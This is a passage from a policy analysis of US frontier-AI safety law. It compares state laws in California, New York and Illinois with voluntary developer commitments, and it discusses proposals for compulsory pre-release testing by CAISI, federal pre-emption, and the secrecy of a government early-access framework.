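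The provisions that did not become law also support the finding. California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too great a risk. It would also have required outside audits, as drafts of S.B. 53 did for a few months in 2025. New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation would once have cost a developer up to $10 million, and each later one up to $30 million.

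Voluntary practice clearly helped the laws to pass by giving legislators a model to copy and making it hard for companies to claim that publishing a framework was impossible. Anthropic supported S.B. 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Although the bill required little of the most open developers, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other trade groups demanded amendments.

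It is harder to tell whether voluntary practice also limited the laws. CSIS suggests that S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards California's mild law once it had passed. But voluntary practice may not have been the cause. Newsom said he objected to S.B. 1047 because it covered only the largest models and so might give the public a false sense of security. The same companies, academics and campaigners also took part in several of these debates, and their compromises could have shaped both the voluntary frameworks and the laws.

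Illinois is the best evidence against a fixed limit on what the law will require. By May 2025, only two developers had committed to compliance reviews, and 14 months later the state made audits compulsory for all large developers. DLA Piper reports that where the California and New York laws differed, Illinois legislators usually chose the stronger version. New York's regulator can also consider adding reporting requirements without a new Act. The laws seem to have started from developers' existing practice, and later ones have gone further where large developers were prepared to accept more. OpenAI endorsed annual audits in June 2026, a month before Illinois's governor signed the bill, though its proposal cited that bill and may have followed it.

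### What remains voluntary

Early access is the most important disclosure that American law doesn't require. A developer can comply with all three state laws without showing an unreleased model to any government. EU law comes closer to requiring it, because the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, for example when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company complies. That power applies to models already on the European market, so it doesn't replace testing before release.

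Developers can also still choose whether to share warnings with rivals, report near misses, admit embedded evaluators and publish full test results instead of summaries. The state laws don't require a developer to hold back a dangerous model unless its own framework promises to do so. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic chose not to release publicly. No authority could have compelled that choice, and another company might have decided differently.

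### Should testing be compulsory?

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once the centre has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. This publication requirement might matter more than mandatory testing, since five leading developers already have testing agreements with CAISI but the public sees few of the results.

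A testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the tester can do the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. If CAISI could finish three evaluations a month, the deadline was one month, and developers submitted eight models at once, five of them could legally be released untested. With its small budget, CAISI could easily fall behind.

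The alternative is to make developers wait until the test is finished. In the same example, the last models would wait nearly three months, and longer if new ones kept arriving. A government could then block a release by working slowly or underfunding the centre. OpenAI's deadline protects developers from this, but gives a company that dislikes testing a reason to want a weak tester. Congress could reduce both problems by making large developers pay for the evaluations. New York already plans to charge them the cost of running its Act.

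Anthropic's first proposal to legislators was more limited. The company wanted the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, and CSIS was surprised that the proposal included no measures to protect model weights. By November 2026, Dario Amodei wanted the law to block models with inadequate safeguards. This would give officials a veto, which OpenAI's plan does not. Both companies stand to gain from regulation, though that doesn't make their proposals wrong. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and they would benefit from replacing several state laws with one federal law.

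Much of the dispute is about *pre-emption*, in which federal law replaces state law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have already created a national standard in practice, since leading developers operate in all of them. OpenAI wants a federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. A draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, but it would also adopt much of their content and have independent organisations verify developers' compliance. The merit of this trade depends on the final text, because a weak federal law could cancel Illinois's audits before they begin.

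The Trump administration also wants to override state laws, but with a much lighter federal law. In December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with laws he considered onerous. When reporters asked whether the Accord was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson has also called for voluntary commitments, while Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

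The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives self-regulation qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the Accord in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Four days earlier, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, a response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, that a federal law could help consumers and companies if it overrode the states' differing rules. The case for self-regulation is strongest where nobody yet knows which tests work, because a company can replace a bad test faster than Congress can amend a law. It is much weaker for publishing a report on time or telling officials about a death, since neither depends on unsettled science.

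The voluntary scheme is also secret, and making it compulsory would not by itself change that. The White House said in August that it would keep its early access framework secret, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to review models with advanced cyber abilities before release, but wants published thresholds and fixed timelines. Under its export controls, the US government for decades published the strength of encryption that required a licence while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the rough level of computing power or hacking ability that triggers a review, without revealing the test questions. Developers would then know when they had to submit a model, and outsiders could ask why a company hadn't submitted one that met the threshold.
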